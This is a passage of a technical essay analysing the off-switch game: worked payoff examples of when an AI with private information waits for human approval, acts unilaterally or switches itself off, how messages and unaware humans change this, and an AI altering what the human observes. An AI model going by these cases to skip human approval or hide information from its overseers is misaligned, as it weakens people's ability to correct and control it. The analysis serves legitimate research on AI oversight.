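Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the probability of each state times the gain from acting in it, and write x⁺ for the larger of x and 0. If u_o is zero, the best payoffs are

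All or nothing: ½ [ w₁⁺ + w₂⁺ + w₃⁺ + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)⁺ ]

Elimination: ½ [ (w₁ + w₂)⁺ + (w₁ + w₃)⁺ + (w₂ + w₃)⁺ ]

By Hlawka's inequality, the all-or-nothing payoff is always at least as large as the elimination payoff. Yet adding noise to the all-or-nothing view can't produce the elimination view, because a human who has learned nothing can't name a false state without sometimes naming the true one. So the all-or-nothing view is at least as good in every such game, even though it isn't more informative. This doesn't affect the results about deference, which use only what the imitation argument proves, that a more informative view is at least as good.

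### Why the noise must be coordinated

If the noise in one observation could depend on the other, garbling could make the players better off. Garber and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Lehrer and colleagues. There are two random numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The human sees one and the AI sees the other. Acting yields a payoff of +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match, and not acting yields 0.

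| Human's number | AI's number is 1 | AI's number is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 |

Ideally, the players would act only in the two good cells. But these lie on a diagonal, so the players can't act in exactly those two, for the same reason as in the File Deletion Game. The best they can do is act in both good cells and one bad one. For example, the AI acts when its number is 1 and waits when it is 2, and the human says yes only when hers is 1. Their average payoff is then (2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 3/4.

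Now suppose the human sees only whether the numbers differ, and the AI sees nothing. The AI always waits, the human says yes when the numbers differ, and the expected payoff is ½ × 2 = 1.

Anyone who knew both numbers could work out whether they differ, so the new observations are a garbling of the old ones in the loose sense. Together, the players used to know both numbers, and they now know less. But their payoff has risen from 3/4 to 1, because the human is told whether the numbers differ, which neither player could work out alone. A coordinated garbling can't give the human this information, because it never lets one player's number affect what the other sees.

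### A better-informed human and an AI that asks less

Better information therefore never lowers the expected payoff under optimal play, but it can make the AI defer less. The AI loses nothing by never waiting for a human who knows nothing it doesn't know, or by always waiting for one who knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, the AI does not always wait more as the human learns more or as the AI learns less.

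Garber and colleagues disprove both parts of this claim. They count an AI as waiting strictly less often if it now waits after only some of the observations that led it to wait before. This is a demanding test, since an AI that stopped waiting after one observation but started waiting after another would not count.

Proposition 4.9, which concerns the human, is based on a variant of the File Deletion Game in which the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code works on versions 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code works on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The AI sees the code's type. All six combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

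| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. On version 2.0 she should say yes, since both types of code work. If she sees a 1, code A averages (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 and code B averages (−5 + 3)/2 = −1, so she should say no whichever type the AI is asking about. The AI can't improve on these answers, so it waits on both types of code. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

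(The appendix to Garber and colleagues' preprint prints 2/3 for this case and reverses the human's policy, so that she says yes to a 1 and no to a 2. With an AI that always waits, that policy would earn −1/2. The figures in the preprint give 1, as does the version Garber and colleagues published at AAAI, a major AI conference, which leaves out the appendix.)

Now let the human see the full version number. She should still say yes on version 2.0, which leaves four policies to check.

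| The human also says yes on | AI's best move with code A | AI's best move with code B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither 1.0 nor 1.1 | wait | wait | 1 |
| 1.0 only | wait | act | 5/6 |
| 1.1 only | act | wait | 4/3 |
| both 1.0 and 1.1 | act or wait | act or wait | 1/2 |

The best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, as the theorem allows. But the AI now waits for the human only on code B and runs code A without asking.

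The human can now tell version 1.1, where code B works, from version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. To use this information, she has to say yes on 1.1 and no on 1.0. Those answers are right for code B but wrong for code A, which does harm on 1.1 and good on 1.0. If the AI asked about code A, the average result would be (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, whereas running it without asking averages (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3.

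One outcome gets worse, since code A now runs on version 1.1 and loses 2, whereas a human who saw only the first digit would have refused it. The pair accepts this loss because the new plan gains 1 from code A on version 1.0 and 3 from code B on version 1.1. The old plan is still available and still earns 1. An AI that had to ask every time would now earn 7/6, so the human's better view helps even without the bypass.

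Adding the two extremes gives a fuller picture. The first and last rows of this table are new calculations from the same payoffs.

| What the human sees | Best expected payoff | Where the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | nowhere, or anywhere if she always says yes |
| first digit of the version | 1 | code A and code B |
| full version number | 4/3 | code B only |
| full version number and code type | 5/3 | code A and code B |

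Each row gives the human strictly more information than the one above it, and the payoff rises every time. Deference becomes necessary for both types of code, then for only one, then for both again. Someone who moved from the second row to the third and checked only how often the AI asked would conclude that the change had made things worse, and might stop before reaching the last row, where the payoff is highest.

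### An AI that knows less and asks less

The other remedy is to restrict what the AI knows, and Proposition 4.11 shows that this can also reduce deference. In the example Garber and colleagues use, an AI assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of introducing new ones. The programmer is a novice or an expert, and the code has few, some or many bugs. The six combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code alone pays 0, and letting the AI try to fix it pays:

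| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The programmer knows her own skill level. Suppose the AI can tell all three levels of bugs apart. With many bugs it should act at once, since both novices and experts welcome its help. With few or some bugs it should ask, because its help benefits only a novice, and only a novice will say yes. The pair then achieves the ideal outcome of all four gains and neither loss, for an expected payoff of (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

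If the AI sees only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, it still asks when there are few. When there are more than a few, its help is worth (3 + 4)/2 = 7/2 on average to a novice and (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 to an expert. Both averages are positive, so it acts without asking. The expected payoff is now 5/3, and the AI asks one third of the time instead of two thirds.

When there are some bugs, the blurred AI should check with the programmer, because an expert would turn it down. It doesn't check because it can't tell this situation from the one with many bugs, where asking would lose the expert's gain of 2. If it asked in both situations, as well as when there are few bugs, the expert would have to give the same answer every time. Her best answer would be no, since the AI's help would be worth (−4 − 1 + 2)/3 = −1 to her on average. That would avoid the loss of 1 with some bugs but give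 up the gain of 2 with many, so the AI needs some information of its own to know when the human's knowledge matters.

Here, too, the extremes fit into a sequence, with the first and last rows calculated from the same payoffs.

| What the AI sees | Best expected payoff | When the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/2 | always |
| few bugs, or more than a few | 5/3 | few bugs |
| few, some or many bugs | 11/6 | few or some bugs |
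| the number of bugs and the programmer's skill | 11/6 | it never needs to |

An AI that observes nothing always waits, by Proposition 4.3. But a designer who only partly limits what the AI observes may get both less deference and a lower payoff. In the last row, the extra information doesn't change the payoff, since the pair had already reached the ideal. The AI could keep asking as before or decide everything alone.

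### Why payoff is predictable and deference is not

When the human has better information, the pair can still reach every outcome they could reach before and may be able to reach new ones, so their best payoff can't fall. But as Garber and colleagues point out, a plan that reaches a new outcome may require the AI to defer more or less than before. The players choose the plan with the best payoff, however much deference it requires.

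In the version example, the new outcome is to run the code everywhere except where it crashes the computer. The pair can reach it only if the human's answers suit code B, but such answers make her a poor judge of code A. In the bug-fixing example, the sharper view lets the pair avoid the one remaining loss with an extra question.

A change in what the players know beforehand may also have no effect on whether the AI asks. Tong's warehouse robot, which alone can detect a damaged shelf bracket, lowers the shared payoff by 100 each time it asks the operator. Under the best joint plan, it asks about a damaged bracket if the chance that the operator would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. This threshold is the same whether damage is common or rare. Since the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged, the operator learns of the damage from the question and no longer needs her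 earlier estimate of the danger.

In Propositions 4.9 and 4.11, Garber and colleagues claim only that games of each kind exist, and they leave open how often such games arise in practice. But their examples work for a range of numbers. In the version example, the AI stops asking about code A once the human sees the full version number, as long as the harm that code A does on version 1.1 is between 1 and 4. If the harm is below 1, the AI already runs code A without asking when the human sees only the first digit. If it is above 4, running code A without asking does harm on average, and in one of the best plans the AI keeps asking about both types. In the bug-fixing example, an expert's loss with some bugs can be anything up to 2 without changing the result.

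## How messages between the human and the AI affect deference

In the games so far, the players exchange only the AI's question and the human's answer. But a human who knows the AI's policy can learn something from being asked. In the File Deletion Game, for example, she can infer from the AI's question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. It can carry at most one bit, since the AI either asks or doesn't.

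If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing from being asked. This may explain why, in the example, the AI asked less once the human could see her full version number. When she could see only the first digit, her best answers were the same for both types of code, so knowing the type would not have helped her. Once she could tell version 1.1 from version 1.0, her best answers depended on the type, and the AI revealed it by asking only about code B.

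The AI may skip some questions to make the others informative. If it had a separate way to report what it saw, and could report everything that bears on the human's answer, it could ask every time. If it can report only part of that, an extra message can make it ask less often.

### Messages that cost nothing

Game theorists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, say economists are wrong both when they assume that such talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and when they assume that nobody should ever believe it.

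The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). A well-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values of what it knows into groups and reports only which group the true value belongs to. How much the sender reveals depends on how closely their interests align. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything in equilibrium if both want the same thing, but its messages convey no information if their interests are directly opposed.

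The off-switch game has common payoffs, so neither player can gain by misleading the other. Messages can still be vague, but only because there are too few of them. For example, an AI with three possible observations and two messages cannot give each observation its own message. If the AI had goals of its own, the human would also have to consider whether to believe it, and the results below would no longer apply.

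Garber and colleagues add a step to the game after the players make their observations and before the AI moves. Both players send a message at the same time, each choosing from a fixed list based only on their own observation. The AI's move can then depend on the human's message as well as the AI's observation, and the human's answer can depend on the AI's message as well as the human's observation. A list of two messages carries one bit, and a list of one conveys nothing, so the original game is the case in which both lists have length one.

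### What a full report achieves

Theorem 5.4 says that longer lists never lower the best expected payoff. The proof is short: the players can ignore the new messages and carry on with their old plan. (The numbering here follows the preprint. In the AAAI version, the results about messages have numbers one higher.)

A player with at least as many messages as possible observations can report exactly what they see. Corollary 5.6 shows that if the AI can do this, then in some optimal policy pair it always waits, and if the human can, then in some optimal policy pair the AI never waits. Both results follow from Proposition 4.3, because after a full report, the sender's observation adds nothing to what the receiver knows.

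In the File Deletion Game, one bit is enough for the AI to tell the human everything it knows, namely whether the code is legacy or modern. If the AI sends this message and always asks, the human approves legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuses the other two combinations. The expected payoff is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is the ideal. Without the message, always asking earns 1 and the best plan earns 7/4. Apart from swapping the two labels, this is the only way for the AI to earn 2 with one bit, because each kind of code should run on one version and not the other, so the AI has to ask about both kinds.

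If the human sends the one-bit message instead, she reports her version, and the AI runs the code in the two good cases and switches itself off in the other two. The payoff is again 2, but the AI never defers to her.

If both players can make full reports, always waiting and never waiting are both optimal. A designer who wants the human to keep the final say can therefore have the AI always wait without lowering the shared payoff.

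### One more set of answers per message

The payoff table shows why partial reports have a different effect. Without messages, the human has to give the same answers in every column where the AI waits, but messages let her vary her answers depending on what the AI told her.

Suppose the AI has k messages. The human can then have k sets of rows, R₁ to Rₖ, on which she says yes, one for each message. For each observation, the AI can act, switch itself off, or wait while sending whichever message brings the best answers. With D(h, a) again standing for the probability of a cell times the average gain from acting there, the most that column a can contribute is

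max( 0, Σ_h D(h, a), Σ_{h in R₁} D(h, a), …, Σ_{h in Rₖ} D(h, a) )

With k = 1, this is the formula for the game without messages. Each extra message adds one entry to the list, and the players choose all the sets together to maximize the total over the columns.

In the File Deletion Game, the players can reach 14 of the 16 patterns without messages. Giving the AI a second message to send lets them reach the other two, the diagonals, one of which is the ideal pattern. If the AI always waits, the second message increases the number of reachable patterns from four to all 16.

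The AI often needs fewer messages than it has observations. To earn the ideal payoff while always waiting for the human, it needs one message for each different set of answers that the ideal requires. In the bug-fixing example, a novice should always accept the AI's help, and an expert should accept it only when there are many bugs. The AI can therefore ask every time and still earn the ideal 11/6 if it can say whether there are many bugs, even if its messages don't distinguish few from some.

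Similarly, if questions are free and Tong's warehouse robot can report whether the bracket is damaged, it can ask about every retrieval and still do as well as it would under the ideal plan, in which it asks only about damaged brackets.

### An extra message that reduces deference

Giving the AI more messages to choose from can make it wait strictly less often (Proposition 5.7). In the earlier examples, a player learned something new about the world. Here, both players' observations stay the same, and the extra messages only let the AI tell the human more of what it already knows.

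The proof is in the appendix to the preprint, which first appeared as *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). The AI sees A1, A2 or A3. A1 and A2 each have probability p, where 0 < p < 1/2, and A3 has probability 1 − 2p. The human sees B1, B2, B3 or B4, which are equally likely whatever the AI sees. Not acting gives a payoff of 0.

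The payoffs are easier to handle after multiplying each by the probability of the AI's observation, which makes p disappear:

| Human sees | AI sees A1 | AI sees A2 | AI sees A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

A plan's expected payoff is the sum of the entries where the action happens, divided by 4. The actual payoffs for A1 and A2 are their entries divided by p, so they are very large when p is small. If p is 0.01, acting on A1 and B1 gains 500 and acting on A1 and B2 loses 1,000, while a mistake on A3 loses about 1.

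This table corrects the preprint's entry for A3 and B3. The preprint gives a payoff of 1/(1 − 2p), which would make the entry +1 instead of +1.5. With +1, the plan that should be the only optimal one ties with a plan in which the AI always waits, so the example doesn't prove the proposition. Any entry strictly between 1 and 2 fixes this. The AAAI version states the proposition but omits the table and refers readers to the preprint for the proof.

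Suppose first that the AI has only one message, so it can't tell the human anything beyond the fact that it is asking. The best plan is for the AI to ask every time and for the human to say yes only on B4. This yields the three +10s, for a payoff of 30/4 = 7.5. If the AI instead acted without asking on A3, that column would yield −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5 rather than 10, and the payoff would fall to 29.5/4 = 7.375.

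With two messages, the players can raise the contribution of each of the first two columns from 10 to 15. The AI sends one message when it sees A1 and the other when it sees A2. The human says yes on B1 and B4 after the first message, and on B2 and B4 after the second.

The AI has no third message for A3. If it asks about A3 using the message for A1, the human will say yes on B1 and B4, and the column will contribute −1 + 10 = 9. Using the message for A2 gives the same total. Acting without asking contributes 9.5, so the AI acts. The plan is worth (15 + 15 + 9.5)/4 = 39.5/4, compared with 39/4 if the AI always waited.

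The players could keep one message for the old set of answers, with a yes only on B4, and use it for both A2 and A3. The AI would then always wait, but the plan would be worth only (15 + 10 + 10)/4 = 35/4. The players do better by using both messages on the high-stakes observations.

With a third message, the AI can report its observation fully. The human can then say yes after seeing B3 or B4 when the AI has seen A3. To reach the ideal payoff, the AI has to wait whatever it observes.

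| AI's messages | Best expected payoff | When the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | always |
| 2 | 9.875 | A1 and A2 only |
| 3 | 10.375 | always |

With two messages, the AI waits with probability 2p. Since p can be arbitrarily small, a single extra message can take the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. The same effect can occur with longer lists of messages. Extending the construction requires adding another rare observation with its own right answers for each additional message, and adjusting the payoffs for the common observation to match.

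A small gain in expected payoff can cause a large loss of deference. When p is 0.01, the AI stops asking in 98 per cent of cases, which raises the expected payoff by only 1/8, from 9.75 to 9.875. A designer who gave the AI the second message but required it to ask every time would still get most of the message's benefit, since the payoff without it was 7.5. In other games, requiring the AI to ask could reduce the payoff much more.

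### Taking a message away from the human

Proposition 5.8 shows that limiting what the human can tell the AI can make the AI ask the human less. This may seem surprising, because a full report from the human lets the AI decide alone.

In the example game with four numbers and five letters, the action has a payoff of +10 or +1 in eight of the 20 combinations and −30 in the other twelve. When the players can't send messages, the AI asks only if it sees X and switches itself off if it sees A, B, C or D, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

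Now let the human send one bit. In the best plan, she reports whether her number is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). If the AI asks, she still says yes on 1 and 3 and no on 2 and 4. The AI does the following:

| AI sees | Human reports 1 or 2 | Human reports 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X | wait | wait |
| A | act | switch off |
| B | wait | switch off |
| C | switch off | act |
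| D | switch off | wait |

For example, when the letter is A, the action does good if the number is 1 or 2. Without the message, the AI couldn't act because the number might be 3 or 4, and it couldn't ask because the human would approve the action if the number were 3. Once she reports that the number is in the lower half, the AI knows that acting is safe. When the letter is B, the action does good only if the number is 1. After the same report, the AI can ask, because she will say yes if the number is 1 and no if it is 2.

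The plan collects all eight gains and avoids every loss, so the expected payoff is 26/20 = 1.3. Taking the bit away reduces it to 1 and changes what the AI does:

| | With the human's bit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI waits | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| AI acts unilaterally | 1/5 | 0 |
| AI switches itself off | 2/5 | 4/5 |

Removing the message therefore halves how often the AI waits, but it also stops the AI from acting without permission. Someone who mainly fears an AI that bypasses its off switch might consider the second column safer, even though the AI defers less and the human gets a lower payoff. Both are changes in deference, so it matters which kind of non-deference a designer wants to prevent.

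The human's messages work differently from the AI's. When the AI sends a message, the human can give a different set of answers in that column. When the human sends one, the AI can make a different move for that group of rows. If G is the group of numbers that she has reported, the AI gets the largest of

0, Σ_{h in G} D(h, a), Σ_{h in G and R} D(h, a)

from column a within that group, by switching off, acting or waiting. The total for the column is the sum over her groups.

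This difference can make a bit much more useful in one direction than in the other. In this game, each of the five letters calls for a different set of answers, so without any message from the human, the AI would need five possible messages to reach an expected payoff of 1.3. With only two possible messages, or one bit, the best expected payoff would be 1.1. With one bit from the human instead, the pair can reach 1.3.

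Giving the human more messages to choose from doesn't keep raising deference either. With three messages, she can report 1 exactly, 2 exactly, or the upper half. The AI can decide for itself after either of the first two reports. After the third, it needs to ask only about X and D, which happens one fifth of the time. With four messages, she can report her number, and the AI never needs to ask. The payoff is 1.3 in all of these cases, so beyond the first bit of information, extra messages only let the pair choose more freely who decides.

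### Limited and complete channels

Under Corollary 5.6, a designer can let the AI report everything relevant and then have it always wait, which secures deference without lowering the payoff. The two propositions don't contradict this, because their surprising cases all involve incomplete reports. They do show that we can't infer that a channel carrying half of the relevant information will achieve half of the effect. In the game with A1, A2 and A3, moving from one message to two raises the payoff by more than moving from two to three, but always waiting becomes optimal again only with the third message.

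Whether a channel is complete depends on the human's decision. The AI doesn't have to transmit everything it knows, as the bug-fixing example shows, but its messages must distinguish any two observations that call for different answers. A label such as "routine" or "high risk" may be enough for one decision and useless for another. Tong's chief executive couldn't find the timing bug herself, but she doesn't need to understand the code. If the AI tells her that the change would cause login failures under heavy use, that might be all she needs to weigh reliability against speed. Telling her only that "this change affects the login system" would not be enough, because that would be equally true of a harmless change.

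A longer list of possible messages also helps only if the human can use it. An AI that writes in ordinary language has an enormous number of possible messages, but if its user reads only a coloured warning label, it effectively has only as many messages as there are labels. A long and accurate report can therefore leave the pair in the same position as if the AI had only one or two messages. The model assumes that the human reads perfectly and without effort, so it doesn't account for the attention that a complete report would require.

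## A human who ignores what the AI's choice reveals

The human in the File Deletion Game can infer from a question that the code is modern only if they know the AI's policy and remember it when the AI asks. Many users would do neither, so it matters whether the odd results about deference depend on this inference.

Garber and colleagues study a human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask her. They call her A-unaware, where A stands for the AI. She says yes if E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | h] is positive, where h is her own observation, and no if it is negative. If it is zero, she may say either. The AI knows she decides this way and chooses its best response.

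In the payoff table, the unaware human says yes on every row with a positive total. These answers are also the best response to an AI that always asks, because a question asked every time carries no information. An AI paired with an unaware human can therefore always get at least the best payoff possible under constant deferral, and it may get more by skipping some questions.

### What people infer from other players' choices

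Economists have a model of limited reasoning in which a level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. The unaware human is at level 1, so she treats the AI as if it moved at random. Such an AI would ask just as often no matter what it saw, so she would learn nothing from its questions.

In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) tested this model on 88 students. Each played 16 games without feedback and earned more for guessing closer to some multiple of a partner's guess. Forty-three students made guesses that exactly matched one of the model's rules in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while 8 played the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify.

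Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, use a variant in which each player assumes that the others are spread over all the lower steps. An average of about 1.5 steps fits the results of many games. In the off-switch game, a human at step 2 gives the same answers as one at step 1, so this average doesn't show that many people look further ahead than the unaware human. An AI at step 1 expects random answers, so it gains nothing by asking. A step-2 human therefore believes that only a step-0 AI would ask her anything, and that it asks at random. (The exception is an observation after which acting is worth exactly zero on average, since a step-1 AI might then ask.) She generally starts to infer something from being asked only at step 3. With an average of 1.5 steps, the model puts about 59 per cent of people at steps 1 and 2, 19 per cent at step 3 or above, and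 the rest at step 0, where they answer at random.

People may reason differently about an AI than about another person. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing game in which more steps of reasoning lead to lower guesses. The average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share choosing zero, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Most of those who chose zero against the chatbots said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero, though both had chosen 50. Part of the difference may come from practice, because everyone faced the chatbots last. Still, a user who thinks an AI reasons carefully is more likely to wonder why it is asking.

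*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes players who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. This bias explains the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays because she overlooks that the other bidders' lower bids were a sign that the item was worth less. In the off-switch game, a human with the full version of this bias would know how often the AI asks but would think that it asks equally often whatever it sees, so she would give the same answers as the unaware human.

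Telling the human the AI's policy might not stop her from ignoring what its choice reveals. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) cites an experiment in which people bid against computers that copied their own past bids. The results are evidence against the idea that players who make this mistake simply hold false beliefs about what others do.

Most people probably fall somewhere between ignoring the AI's question and interpreting it perfectly. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments in which people could learn from earlier participants' choices. On average, participants went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although even odds should have been enough. This estimate depends on how he calculated the payoffs, but it suggests that people give others' choices some weight, but too little.

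### Which results survive

Proposition 6.4 states that both surprising results about information still hold with an unaware human. Giving her more information can make the AI wait less, and so can giving the AI less information. The proof reuses the examples with three versions of the operating system and with the novice and expert programmers, because the human's best answers in those examples are already the ones an unaware human would give.

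In the version example, a human who sees only the first digit says no to a 1, where the average payoff is −3/4, and yes to a 2, where it is +3. If she sees the full number, the average payoffs are −2 for version 1.0, +1/2 for 1.1 and +3 for 2.0, so she says no only to 1.0. In the bug-fixing example, the AI's help is worth +3 on average to a novice and −1 to an expert, however clearly the AI sees the bugs, so the novice says yes and the expert says no. These answers match the optimal plans, so the AI's best replies do not change.

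In the File Deletion Game, too, an unaware human gives the same answers as in the optimal plan, so the AI still runs legacy code without asking and the payoff is still 7/4.

Decoding does matter in the game with two random numbers, where acting has a payoff of +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Whichever number the human sees, acting averages +1/2, so an unaware human always says yes. The best the AI can then do is let the action happen every time, for an average payoff of 1/2. To average 3/4, the human has to realise that the AI asks only when its number is 2, and refuse when hers is also 2. She will refuse even if she isn't certain of this, as long as she puts the chance that the AI asks regardless of its number below two thirds.

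The table compares expected payoffs in five of the games, and includes new calculations from the same definitions.

| Game | AI always asks | Unaware human | Optimal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File Deletion Game | 1 | 7/4 | 7/4 |
| Three versions, human sees full number | 7/6 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Bug fixing, AI sees few, some or many bugs | 3/2 | 11/6 | 11/6 |
| Two random numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Four numbers and five letters, no messages | 0 | 0 | 1 |

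In the first three games, the AI gains just as much from skipping questions when the human ignores what a question implies. In the last two, the AI gains from skipping questions only because the human can work out what a question implies. If the human ignores this, the gain disappears and the AI can always defer without lowering the payoff.

Implicit communication therefore can't explain every case in which an AI doesn't defer. The account based on reachable outcomes covers all five games. The AI still picks the best outcome it can reach given an unaware human's answers, and sometimes that means not waiting.

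Garber and colleagues go too far when they write that all their unintuitive results hold for an unaware human. This human ignores the AI's explicit messages as well as its implicit ones. In the game where a second message made the AI stop asking about its most common observation, she would still say yes only on B4, and the AI would still ask every time.

### When a better view lowers the payoff

For an optimal pair, more information never lowers the expected payoff. Proposition 6.3 shows that when the human is unaware, giving the AI more information still never lowers it, but giving the human more information can. Her answers don't depend on the AI's policy, so the AI can treat her as part of its environment and faces an ordinary decision problem, in which more information never lowers the expected payoff of the best policy.

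To see how the human's own information can hurt, suppose she sees 1, 2 or 3 and the AI sees A or B. All six combinations are equally likely, and not acting gives a payoff of 0.

| Human sees | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human sees her exact number, she says yes only when it is 1, because saying yes on a 2 has an average payoff of −1/2. The AI's best reply is to ask every time, which gives an expected payoff of (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

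Now suppose she sees only whether her number is 3. If it isn't, acting averages (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 1/4, so she says yes. The AI asks when it sees A, which yields the payoffs of +1 and +2. When it sees B, it switches itself off, because asking would gain 1 in one case and lose 3 in another. The expected payoff rises to (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

With the sharper view, the AI asks the unaware human more questions, but her payoff is lower because the view leads her to refuse on a 2, and she can't be relied on to notice that the AI is asking only about A. A human who understood the AI's policy would say yes on a 2 and earn 1/2 with either view.

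An AI that could choose what this human sees would therefore have a reason to hide the difference between 1 and 2. Hiding it gives her no information about A or B. It only gets her to agree to something she would otherwise refuse, although she benefits on average.

### An AI that interferes with what the human sees

The off-switch game gives the AI no way to change the human's view. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a broader family of games in which it can. The human and the AI still share a payoff, and only the human knows her preferences, but play can last many rounds and each player's actions can affect what the other observes. An action by the AI counts as interference if another action would have given the human a more informative observation with the same effects on the world and the same immediate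 payoff.

They find three reasons for a well-meaning AI to interfere. The first is to pass on something it knows. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming graphics chips, and installs one. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. The best plan is to remove the incompatible versions, so that she can take the shortened list at face value and still choose well.

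In this example, the AI interferes in every optimal pair. If the AI has no private information, or can tell the human everything it knows, some optimal pair avoids interference. Emmons and colleagues also prove that interference is never necessary if we judge the AI's whole policy instead of single actions. A user who knows the policy can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible.

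The second reason for interference is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user choosing between two computers in a cluster picks the one she likes better. If both have ordinary processors, her choice doesn't show whether she would prefer one with graphics chips. An AI that will later choose on her behalf can learn this by making one of them look like a graphics machine. If she chooses only for the immediate benefit, the best plan requires this trick, and even the AI's policy as a whole counts as interference. She could make the trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code for her preference, but she and the AI would have to agree on the code in advance. With full communication in both directions, they would need neither the code nor the trick.

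The third reason is that the human makes mistakes, more often when the options look similar. In one example, one of two command settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. In one standard model of error, the human earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

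Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities. The human sees one, and the AI sees the other for some products. The AI can hide products from the human. When the AI had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more the AI knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to the point where hiding wasted too much of what the human knew.

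They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the AI's policy still forms accurate beliefs on average, even when the AI interferes. But the unaware human's beliefs can be wrong on average. With the blurred view in the previous example, she thinks saying yes is worth 1/4 on average. It is actually worth 3/2, because the AI asks only about A. Her mistake is harmless only because the AI shares her payoff.

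### Why full optimality is demanding

Optimal play is demanding for the human, and an optimal plan is also hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard by turning MAX-CUT, a problem already known to be hard, into an off-switch game. The task in MAX-CUT is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

The human and the AI each see one point in a network of n points, possibly the same one, and all n² pairs are equally likely. The payoff from acting is n² if a link joins the two points, −n⁴ if they are the same point, and 0 otherwise. The payoff from not acting is 0.

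1. The AI should never act without asking. Whatever point it sees, the human may be seeing the same one, and that loss outweighs all the possible gains.
2. The AI therefore picks a set of points on which to ask, and the human picks a set on which to say yes. The sets must not overlap, because a single shared point costs more than all the links in the network could earn.
3. Each link between the two sets adds n² with probability 1/n², or 1 to the expected payoff. The best expected payoff is therefore the largest number of links that any division can cut.

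A fast method for finding optimal pairs would thus solve MAX-CUT as well. The problem is hard only when both players have many possible observations. If either has just a few, a computer can try all of that player's policies and work out the other's best reply to each. In the many-round games of Emmons and colleagues, the problem is NEXP-hard, so no method can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game.

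When the human is unaware, the time needed to find a solution grows only polynomially with the size of the game. For each of her observations, we work out whether the action does good on average, and for each of the AI's, we compare acting, waiting and switching off. But this solution can be much worse than the optimal one. In a network of three points that are all linked to each other, the optimal pair cuts two links and earns 2. The unaware human always refuses, because each row contains one loss of 81 and two gains of 9, so she and the AI earn nothing.

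## Repeated play, costly feedback, human error and several AIs

In the partially observable game, the AI stops deferring because it knows something the human doesn't. In the setting considered here, the human knows the action's payoff, as in the 2017 game, and the AI has no private information. Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper then guarantees that waiting is optimal, provided that the human makes no mistakes, asking the human doesn't lower the payoff, the game lasts one round and there is one AI. Dropping any one of the first three conditions can make the AI stop deferring. Adding more AIs can do so only if the human sometimes makes mistakes.

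### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Adults make mistakes too, though mostly when little is at stake. To model this, the 2017 paper has the human allow an action of payoff U with probability

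π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

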